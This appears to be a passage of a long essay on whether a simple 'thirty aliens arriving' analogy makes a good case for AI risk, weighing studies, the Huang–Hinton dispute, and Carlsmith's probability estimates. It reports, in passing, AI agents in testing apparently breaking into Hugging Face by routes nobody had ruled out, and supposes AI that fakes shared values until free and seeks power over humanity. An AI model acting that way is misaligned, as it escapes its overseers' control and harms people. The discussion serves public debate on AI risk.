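The message presents the arrival as certain, so it does nothing to persuade someone who doubts that AI of this kind will arrive. Dynomight's premise that such AI is "entirely possible" is easier to defend.

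The older versions have also aged. Thirty years from the publication of Russell's book is 2049, close to the median date that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for general intelligence if it comes this century, but Amodei's date is next year. According to the 2014 article, hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes did serious research on the problem. One of the four, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024. But the leading AI companies now employ safety researchers and several governments test new models, so the "out of office" reply is no longer a fair description of humanity's response, although humanity continues to fund AI development.

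### Finding the premise someone rejects

A thought experiment can also show what people disagree about, even if it doesn't settle the argument. If a sceptic is worried about the thirty aliens, the disagreement is about AI. Otherwise, it is about what intelligence can do or how likely the aliens are to be friendly.

One reader told dynomight that the aliens would probably be fine for two hundred years. He didn't dispute that they might come, but he expected them to help with more immediate dangers in the meantime. He compared them to breeder reactors, which are risky but could limit global warming. His disagreement was about the balance of risks, so evidence about the pace of AI would not have resolved it.

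Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such differences on a larger scale. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of these conclusions, 209 were about existential risk. The models then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' in 9,182 pairs and classified the conclusions as contradictory in 82% of them. For arguments about jobs, the figure was 37%.

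The guests rarely disagreed about present facts. On existential risk, they differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

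This supports Dynomight's conjecture about as much as the comment threads did. Dynomight thinks people mostly disagree about whether very capable AI will arrive, but the guests also disagreed about what effects it would have.

LeCun expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and he expects these assistants to block its messages much as a spam filter does. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. In effect, he adds to the analogy a second ship whose crew works for us. He could find the first ship worrying and still be relaxed about AI, and the debate could then turn to whether the second crew would be reliable.

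Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. The spaceship analogy is less useful here, because he is already worried about superintelligence.

Koçak and colleagues also found that pessimists make longer arguments, as Dynomight complains, but the difference is small. The pessimists' conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and the optimists' on 5.47. About three-quarters of all conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated.

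These results come from the guests of a single podcast. Language models did most of the sorting, although two people checked the arguments of thirty speakers. People may also have reasons they don't give to an interviewer.

### Whether alien stories persuade anyone

Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could kill everyone, also compares superintelligence to an alien species. NDTV quotes him as saying that the thought of an alien mind is "pretty terrifying even without any concrete scenario". Being able to frighten people without a concrete scenario is very useful to campaigners, but critics object to it.

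Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including aliens, in *AI is Like…* (2023), a review of how such comparisons affect policy. He argues that the choice of metaphor influences which problems lawmakers notice and which existing laws seem to fit. Product liability law is an obvious fit if AI is seen as a product, but it is less clear which law would fit if AI is seen as an alien.

Some experimental evidence, though shaky, suggests that a metaphor can change which policy people prefer. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report on crime in an imaginary city. When the report called crime a beast, 71% of readers wanted tougher enforcement, compared with 54% when it called crime a virus. Gerard Steen and two colleagues ran similar experiments in 2014 and found no effect of the metaphor.

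Averaged over many studies, the effect is small. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard's 2002 meta-analysis found that metaphorical messages persuaded slightly better than literal ones, with a correlation of r = 0.07. In standard deviations, that is a difference of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.14.

If people's answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the metaphor shifts them by about 3.5 points. That is less than the 4.7-point shift that random members of the British public produced in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations.

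Experiments on AI risk itself have mostly used plainer material. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The first result is unsurprising, and the second matters more because critics often claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

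The alien-spaceship analogy may not suit AI experts. When Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate writing on AI safety in 2022, the researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field. But in Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main steps in the long argument, which is one reason to prefer Dynomight's simpler vocabulary.

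None of these studies tested an alien story, so they can't show whether thirty weak aliens persuade people better than an invasion fleet, or better than a plain statement of the risk. It wouldn't be hard to find out. Researchers could give people the spaceship, Amodei's country, the long argument or an unrelated text at random, then ask them how likely very capable AI is and how dangerous it would be. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, they would need

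n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.14² = 800

people in each group, or 3,200 altogether. They should also ask again some months later, since most of the AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had gone by then.

Hinton suspects a different obstacle, the belief that chatbots are "just stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding them. In the abstract of *Living with Alien Beings*, a talk at MIT, he disputes this belief and promises to speculate on why the public isn't more scared. If he is right, better stories about aliens will do little to persuade people who hold it.

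### Huang's charge and Hinton's reply

The best-known critic of this kind of talk is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on. In January 2026, he said that respected people had done a lot of damage with an end-of-the-world "science fiction narrative", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the 'AI 'doomer narrative'*. He thought the narrative was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer.

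Huang went further in September, when Ezra Klein asked him on his podcast about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Huang's answer: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He called such predictions hurtful and said they might frighten young people out of going to college. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) adds that he called Hinton irresponsible and brought up Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists.

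Huang is right about the number. Hinton told CNN in August, before the podcast, that estimates like his were a "wild guess", and in the 2025 interview he called them "gut feelings". His figure has also varied. In that interview it was about 20% within 20 years, and in Toronto he "optimistically" put the risk of extinction below 15%.

He is also right that Hinton was wrong about radiologists. Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outdo them within five years, but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in the field. Hinton now says he was wrong by about a factor of three, which would move the date to around 2031. Anyone who had avoided radiology on his advice would have missed a good career. But Hinton also spent decades insisting that neural networks would work when most of his colleagues thought they wouldn't. He and his students proved it in 2012 with an image-recognition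 program that ran on two Nvidia graphics cards.

Huang's claim that frightening people does harm is also a prediction. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on fear appeals, many of them about health, and found that frightening messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, by about 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, which Hinton's invasion-fleet analogy does not.

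Hinton replied to his critics in the *Guardian* interview. According to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he said he was conveying a serious possibility that AI would wipe us out, not predicting that it would. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing, and added that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

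The bus analogy shows that a 10% risk is high, which Huang hadn't denied, but it gives no reason to believe the 10% figure. A bus company could calculate its risk from past crashes, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. Huang told CBS News, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and that figure isn't based on past cases either. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that Hinton told CNN that Huang's confidence was misplaced because no one can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before.

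The two men's numbers are also closer than they sound. Huang's zero was for 2030, in response to Coxon, while Hinton's 10 to 20% covers several decades. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over 30 years, the share falling in the first four would be

1 − 0.9^(4/30) ≈ 1.4%.

This isn't zero, but the two would have little to argue about before 2030 if Huang didn't also reject the longer forecast.

Hinton told NDTV that Huang has "a large financial interest" in not slowing AI down, because he wants to sell more chips. Nvidia is worth $5.3 trillion, so that interest is real, and it is a reason to check Huang's claims carefully but not to think them false. Huang responded to CBS News that Nvidia's value depends on the industry deploying its products safely.

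Huang's complaint is about forecasts, and Dynomight's spaceship scenario gives no probability that the aliens are dangerous. A story can still frighten people without a number, however, and the word "invasion" does so before anyone has given a reason. Hinton's fleet is therefore much more open to Huang's complaint than Dynomight's thirty unarmed visitors with unknown plans.

Huang was less dismissive when discussing an actual event, the attack on Hugging Face. Hinton told the *Guardian* that the attack was the sort of thing that "used to be the domain of science fiction". According to Dina, Huang told Klein that it had revealed two engineering problems: the testers hadn't isolated the agents properly, and nobody had made clear to the agents which ways of reaching their objective were off limits. He said that if the labs can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He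 supports outside safety auditors and expects the computing power that companies use for evaluation to grow perhaps tenfold.

He doesn't want new laws, because he thinks companies that release unsafe products are already liable for the damage. Liability is a sensible way to deal with a break-in at Hugging Face, but it would be no use in the case Hinton has in mind, because no one would survive to bring a lawsuit.

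## What the argument does and does not establish

According to the short argument, not knowing what a very capable AI would be like is a reason to be concerned about its arrival. But some people argue that if nobody can say what will happen, nobody has given us a reason to worry.

### Radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen gave a well-known version of this view in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He says most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which their country was dominant and no truly radical technology arrived. He thinks AI will change that and nobody can foresee how, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. AI might destroy us, but he considers this a distant possibility, as he does every other future people imagine. Since fire and printing turned out well on balance, he favors going ahead with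 AI.

Cowen also explains why people who discuss AI risk tend to become gloomier. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so you can describe a disaster in one sentence, while describing a future in which everything works together takes a book. If you start from a blank page, disaster is the easiest thing to imagine, and you may mistake this for evidence that it is likely.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship, a hundred miles long, on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and hardly anyone would find this reassuring. The ship's size adds to the alarm, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Not knowing what Dynomight's thirty aliens want is likewise no reason to think they want something harmless.

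Alexander then looks for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind, perhaps that we should start from how often similar things have killed everyone. The answer depends on what counts as similar. Alexander suggests that there have been about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none of which wiped us out, but also that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor died out each time.

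An old rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such records into forecasts. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The list of inventions gives an estimate of 1/102, or about 1%, and the list of extinct species gives 13/14, or about 93%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the choice of list. Neither list fits AI well, because earlier inventions could not outthink their inventors and the extinct species did not train their successors on their own writings.

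Cowen may instead be counting outcomes. The aliens on the starship might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium for their reactor. If you list a hundred possibilities and only one is that they kill everybody, the risk may seem to be 1%. Alexander points out that thinking up another hundred would halve that figure without making us any safer.

Alexander makes a similar mistake when he says we should give a statement a 50% probability if we are totally uncertain about it. "The aliens will kill us", "the aliens will enslave us" and "the aliens will leave us alone" can't all have a 50% probability, because at most one of them can be true. He estimated a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and he reached that number by thinking about AI, not by applying the rule.

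Cowen has a better defence than the ones Alexander considers. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can foresee what pausing its development will do either, so we should also doubt the people who want to intervene. That is a good reason to distrust confident plans, including Cowen's own plan to go ahead, but it isn't a reason to be unconcerned. The printing press helped to spread the Reformation, and Europeans then fought over religion for more than a century. Someone who worried about the press in 1450 would have been right, even though we are glad to have it.

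A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the* observed that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. People usually apply this reasoning only to the side they disagree with.

Pessimists make a version of the mistake when they argue that an AI will almost certainly have a terrible goal because most of the goals a mind could have would be terrible for us. Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such arguments to one popular with creationists, that proteins must have had a designer because hardly any of the 20^100 (about 10^130) ways to string together 100 amino acids make a working protein. The creationist argument fails because evolution doesn't pick sequences at random.

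Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' list of gaps in the long argument, thinks AI might learn human values about as well as it has learned faces. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks nothing like a face, and a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share our values until it is free to act, since its real goals could be almost anything.

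Our ignorance about the aliens means we can't be sure they will be harmless, but it doesn't by itself justify a high or low probability of disaster.

### "Tell me exactly how they would hurt us"

People who aren't worried about the ship often ask for details of what the aliens would do. You can answer that the aliens might get rich, advise a president or play rival governments off against each other, but each story is easy to find fault with. The sceptic may then feel that there is nothing to worry about.

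The implausibility of each specific takeover story doesn't show that the overall risk is low, because a detailed story is always less likely than the general claim it illustrates. Suppose the aliens could take power in 50 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 0.2% chance. A sceptic could correctly call every one of them far-fetched, and the total risk would still be 10%.

Yudkowsky and others often answer the demand for details with chess. If you play the world champion, you can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. In fact you can't know them, because if you could, you would be as good as the champion. Chess players have a formula for this kind of confidence. On the Elo rating scale, a player who is D points weaker than the opponent can expect to score, on average,

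1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. At a gap of 800 points, that is about 0.01. The formula has nothing in it about openings or endgames.

The chess comparison offers some evidence about how a conflict with the thirty aliens would end, but not about whether one would happen, because we know a chess opponent is trying to beat us and the aliens may not be. The evidence about the outcome is also limited. We trust Elo ratings because they summarise thousands of past games, and there is no record of humans competing against aliens.

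Chess players normally start with equal armies, but in 2016 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played four games against Komodo, a program far stronger than any human, with a head start in each, such as an extra pawn. He drew three and lost one. If one pawn can make up for that much skill, eight billion people with police forces and armies can presumably make up for a good deal of the aliens' greater skill. But the aliens could persuade some people to side with them, whereas Komodo couldn't win over its opponent's pieces.

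Grace adds that extra skill is useful only where there is room to improve. For example, nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. The weather is so chaotic that even a superb forecaster probably couldn't predict it much further ahead than we can. In contests between people, such as lawsuits and advertising, both sides can get better help and end up where they started. Overall, she thinks there is probably a lot of room to improve on human ability.

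She also doubts that intelligence generally beats other advantages, such as money, allies and a reputation for honesty. For example, elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. A commenter quoted by The Argument made the same point about the mathematician Terence Tao, who is much smarter than nearly everyone but doesn't have the power over other adults that adults have over toddlers.

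A common reply is that all humans have nearly the same ability, so we can learn little about a much larger gap by comparing them. Grace answers this with chess as well. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while the step from random moves to amateur play is between 400 and 2,800 points, by rough guesses. Programs needed about four decades to get from amateur level to beating the world champion in 1997. So in chess, the human range is more than a tiny part of the scale. But even if that holds for other skills, nobody has met a person as far above Tao as Tao is above most people.

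It is still reasonable to ask how the aliens could hurt us. If many clever people spent years looking for a way the aliens could gain power and found none that might work, we should worry less, though this would be less reassuring than if the aliens themselves had looked and found none. People who have to prevent the harm also need details, just as a bank needs to know how thieves might get in to decide where to put its cameras.

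### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to put numbers on the long argument. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand what they would gain by having power over people, and are better than the best humans at tasks that bring power. He gives a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier claims are true.

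| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power against our wishes than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
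| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith tells readers to hold these numbers very lightly. When he tried low and high values for each claim, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

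In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He didn't say in that note which of the six probabilities had changed, but raising only the two 40% probabilities, to 57% each, would give 10.4%.

Carlsmith's first two claims in the table are about whether powerful AI will arrive, which is roughly the subject of Dynomight's second premise. The other four are about what happens afterwards, which Dynomight addresses with one question about a spaceship. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for those four gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. Someone who accepted his original figures would therefore think that such an AI, if people had good reason to build it, had about a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Most people would call that risk concerning, but it is far too low to justify expecting doom.

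### Too many steps, or too few

Multiplying many probabilities can give an answer that is much too low. With enough effort, anyone can break a prediction into stages, give each a middling probability and end up with a tiny number. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* notes that this works even for predictions that come true.

Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance 0.5^6, or about 2%. After Trump passed four of them, Silver's method would have given him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%. He won the nomination.

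The trouble is that the stages weren't independent. Suppose there was an even chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Looking at any single stage in advance, you would say 50%. But his chance of getting through all six was

0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 ≈ 27%,

not 2%. Each success makes it more likely that he is the strong kind of candidate, so the probability for the next stage should rise.

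Carlsmith knows about this problem, so he estimates each probability assuming that the earlier claims are true, which makes the arithmetic correct. But he worries that people can't properly imagine having learned that those claims are true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, we would know that warnings, laws and market pressure had all failed, and a 40% chance of worse to come might seem low.

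He mentions two other biases. People are reluctant to give any claim a probability near 100%, so every extra step tends to lower the overall probability. AI could also cause a catastrophe in ways that don't fit all six claims. He would add a percentage point or two for cases where AI seeks power by some other path, and he leaves out disasters in which people use AI to seize power.

As a check, he also wrote a version with only three steps: people can build such systems (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones cause a catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%, but he admits that he already knew what answer to expect, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

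Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, has a different objection to lists of premises. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked for a standard statement of the case for disaster, with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger answered that people who expect disaster came to that view gradually, through many separate pieces of evidence, rather than by a tidy deduction. If so, refuting one piece should make them somewhat less worried, but it wouldn't defeat their whole case the way refuting a premise defeats a deduction.

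There are mistakes on the other side too. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the claim that people often forget to multiply the probabilities at all. A thief with a 90% chance of opening each of ten locks has only a 35% chance of opening all ten, if the locks are independent, but his plan probably sounds more likely to succeed than that.

Listing alternative routes to disaster has the opposite effect from listing required steps, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains. If there are 20 independent routes and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the true figure for each route is 1%, that chance is 18%, and few people can tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance by introspection.

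A short argument has these problems too. Carlsmith warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to be true. Someone who feels uneasy about the ship may have assumed that the aliens have ambitious plans, that governments will let them trade, and that nobody will notice trouble in time. Dynomight's story includes none of these assumptions, and readers don't have to estimate their probabilities. That makes the short argument a good way to start a conversation with someone who hasn't thought about AI risk. Anyone who wants to know how large the risk is will have to spell out the assumptions and estimate how likely they are, much as Carlsmith does.

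### Other minimal arguments

Several writers have tried to make a shorter case without aliens. *The basic case for doom* opens with the complaint that Yudkowsky's parables and metaphors hide a straightforward argument.

Linch (2026) also argues without a parable in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*. Linch argues that companies are building AI that will be better than humans at almost everything of economic or military importance. Much of it will pursue goals in the real world, because a system that runs a whole factory is worth more than one that advises the manager. Linch adds that nobody can specify what these systems will want or check what they will do, so this "can all end very badly". Linch stresses that the systems needn't be evil or conscious. They might kill us as a side effect, as soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War killed bats.

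Linch's argument requires readers to accept more than Dynomight's. Linch predicts that such AI will come and gives reasons to expect it to have goals of its own, which lets him answer someone who says that AI will just be a better chatbot. Dynomight says only that such AI might come, and avoids having to argue for goals by choosing aliens, who obviously have them.

His conclusion also grows stronger. He starts with what "can" happen and finishes by saying that if you share the world with far more capable beings who want different things, the default is that you don't get what you want. In a comment on *The simplest case for AI catastrophe*, he says he deliberately left out many of his usual signs of uncertainty to make the article more enjoyable to read. Without them, a reader can't tell how sure he is.

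The blogger Lovre's *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* has only two premises. The first is that AI will probably change every part of life more, and faster, than anything since our species began. The second is that such change is hard to steer, especially when powerful countries, companies and AIs have different goals. Lovre concludes that the result could be very bad for people. He doesn't say whether the danger comes from AI with strange goals, governments or something else, and he finds arguments about the exact probability of doom distracting.

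Lovre's first premise is much bolder than anything in the spaceship scenario, and his conclusion is weaker, because it leaves nearly everything possible. Cowen could accept the whole argument, since he too expects AI to change almost everything and thinks nobody can predict how. They differ about what to do next. Lovre wants governments and companies that can respond sensibly to surprises, a deeper understanding of the technology, peace, and laws that would let AIs trade with us on good terms. These would also be useful in dealing with the thirty aliens, whatever they turned out to want.

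As background to the six claims, Carlsmith gives his own two-sentence version of the argument: intelligent agents are an extremely powerful force for changing the world, and building agents much more intelligent than us is playing with fire. Some people support this by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to mice.

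### Corporations

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something false. Grace thinks the long argument may have this fault, because you can replace "AI" with "corporations" and most of it still works.

Corporations pursue goals. Nobody knows how to give a company a goal that fully matches human welfare, and a company that pursues only revenue may serve people well until it has enough influence to harm them. Companies can also do things that no individual could. By the same reasoning, we should expect corporations to destroy us or gradually take control of the future. Grace says they do cause real problems, but we don't usually think of those problems as threats to our existence.

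She expects people to reply that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, or that corporations aren't intelligent or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She answers that the argument about AI must then include these conditions. Its proponents have to show that AI will be more intelligent, more single-minded and harder to rein in than a company.

Carlsmith argues that a large company can outdo an individual at work it can divide among many people, but that human abilities still limit it and human values still guide it. A hundred thousand employees can build an airliner, but they can't use an idea that none of them can understand. A company staffed entirely by machines wouldn't have these limits.

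The East India Company is a useful case because it gained more power than any modern firm has. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants, and by the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India. So a corporation with ordinary commercial aims can take over a large part of the world. But most of its soldiers were Indian, and in 1857 many of them mutinied. The British brutally crushed the rebellion, and in 1858 Parliament took away the company's power to govern. An AI that ran its own weapons and factories would not depend, as the company did, on people who could turn against it, but no AI runs its own weapons and factories yet.

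Grace's parallel is less of a problem for the short argument, which concludes only that the aliens' arrival would be concerning. Drawing the same conclusion about a powerful corporation with unknown aims isn't absurd, and that concern is roughly why countries have competition laws.

Grace's conclusion is close to Dynomight's. She thinks enough of the open questions could turn out badly to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she doesn't see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

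### From concern to policy

Dynomight conceded to a reader on Lemmy that being concerned about something doesn't tell you what to do about it. The reader had asked how big the risk is and over what period, what tools could reduce it, how much they cost, how likely they are to work, and how AI might help with other dangers.

A simple calculation shows why the other numbers matter. Suppose someone proposes delaying very capable AI by two years so that researchers can make it safer. Suppose also that this AI would save five million lives a year through better medicine, or about one in twelve of the people who now die each year. The delay then costs ten million lives. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the delay is worthwhile when

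(reduction in risk) × 8 billion > 10 million,

which means that it has to reduce the risk by more than 0.125 percentage points.

| Risk without the delay | Risk with the delay | Expected lives saved | Lives lost by waiting | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 40 million | 10 million | Yes |
| 5% | 4.95% | 4 million | 10 million | No |
| 20% | 19.9% | 8 million | 10 million | No |
| 1% | 0.8% | 16 million | 10 million | Yes |

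These numbers are invented, but they show that the size of the risk isn't enough to decide whether to delay. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should reject a delay that achieves almost nothing, and someone who puts it at 1% should accept one that works well. Two people who both put it at 5% can also disagree about the delay if they differ on whether researchers would use the two years well.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. AI might protect us from other catastrophes, such as a pandemic. If it would lower those risks by 0.1 percentage points a year, a two-year delay would add 0.2 points of risk, and the benefit in the top row would fall from 40 million lives to 24 million. A delay might also backfire if only the careful companies observed it, because a careless one could then take the lead. But counting the people who would never be born because of a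 catastrophe makes the loss so much larger that even a tiny reduction in risk can justify a long wait. Whether to count them is a moral question that the spaceship story doesn't help answer.

Cheaper measures are easier to justify. If $10 billion of safety research and testing lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. The United States government routinely requires safety measures that cost several million dollars per life saved. But this calculation holds only if the money reduces the risk. Dynomight thinks the danger justifies spending a lot, but isn't "quite sure how to use those resources" to reduce it.
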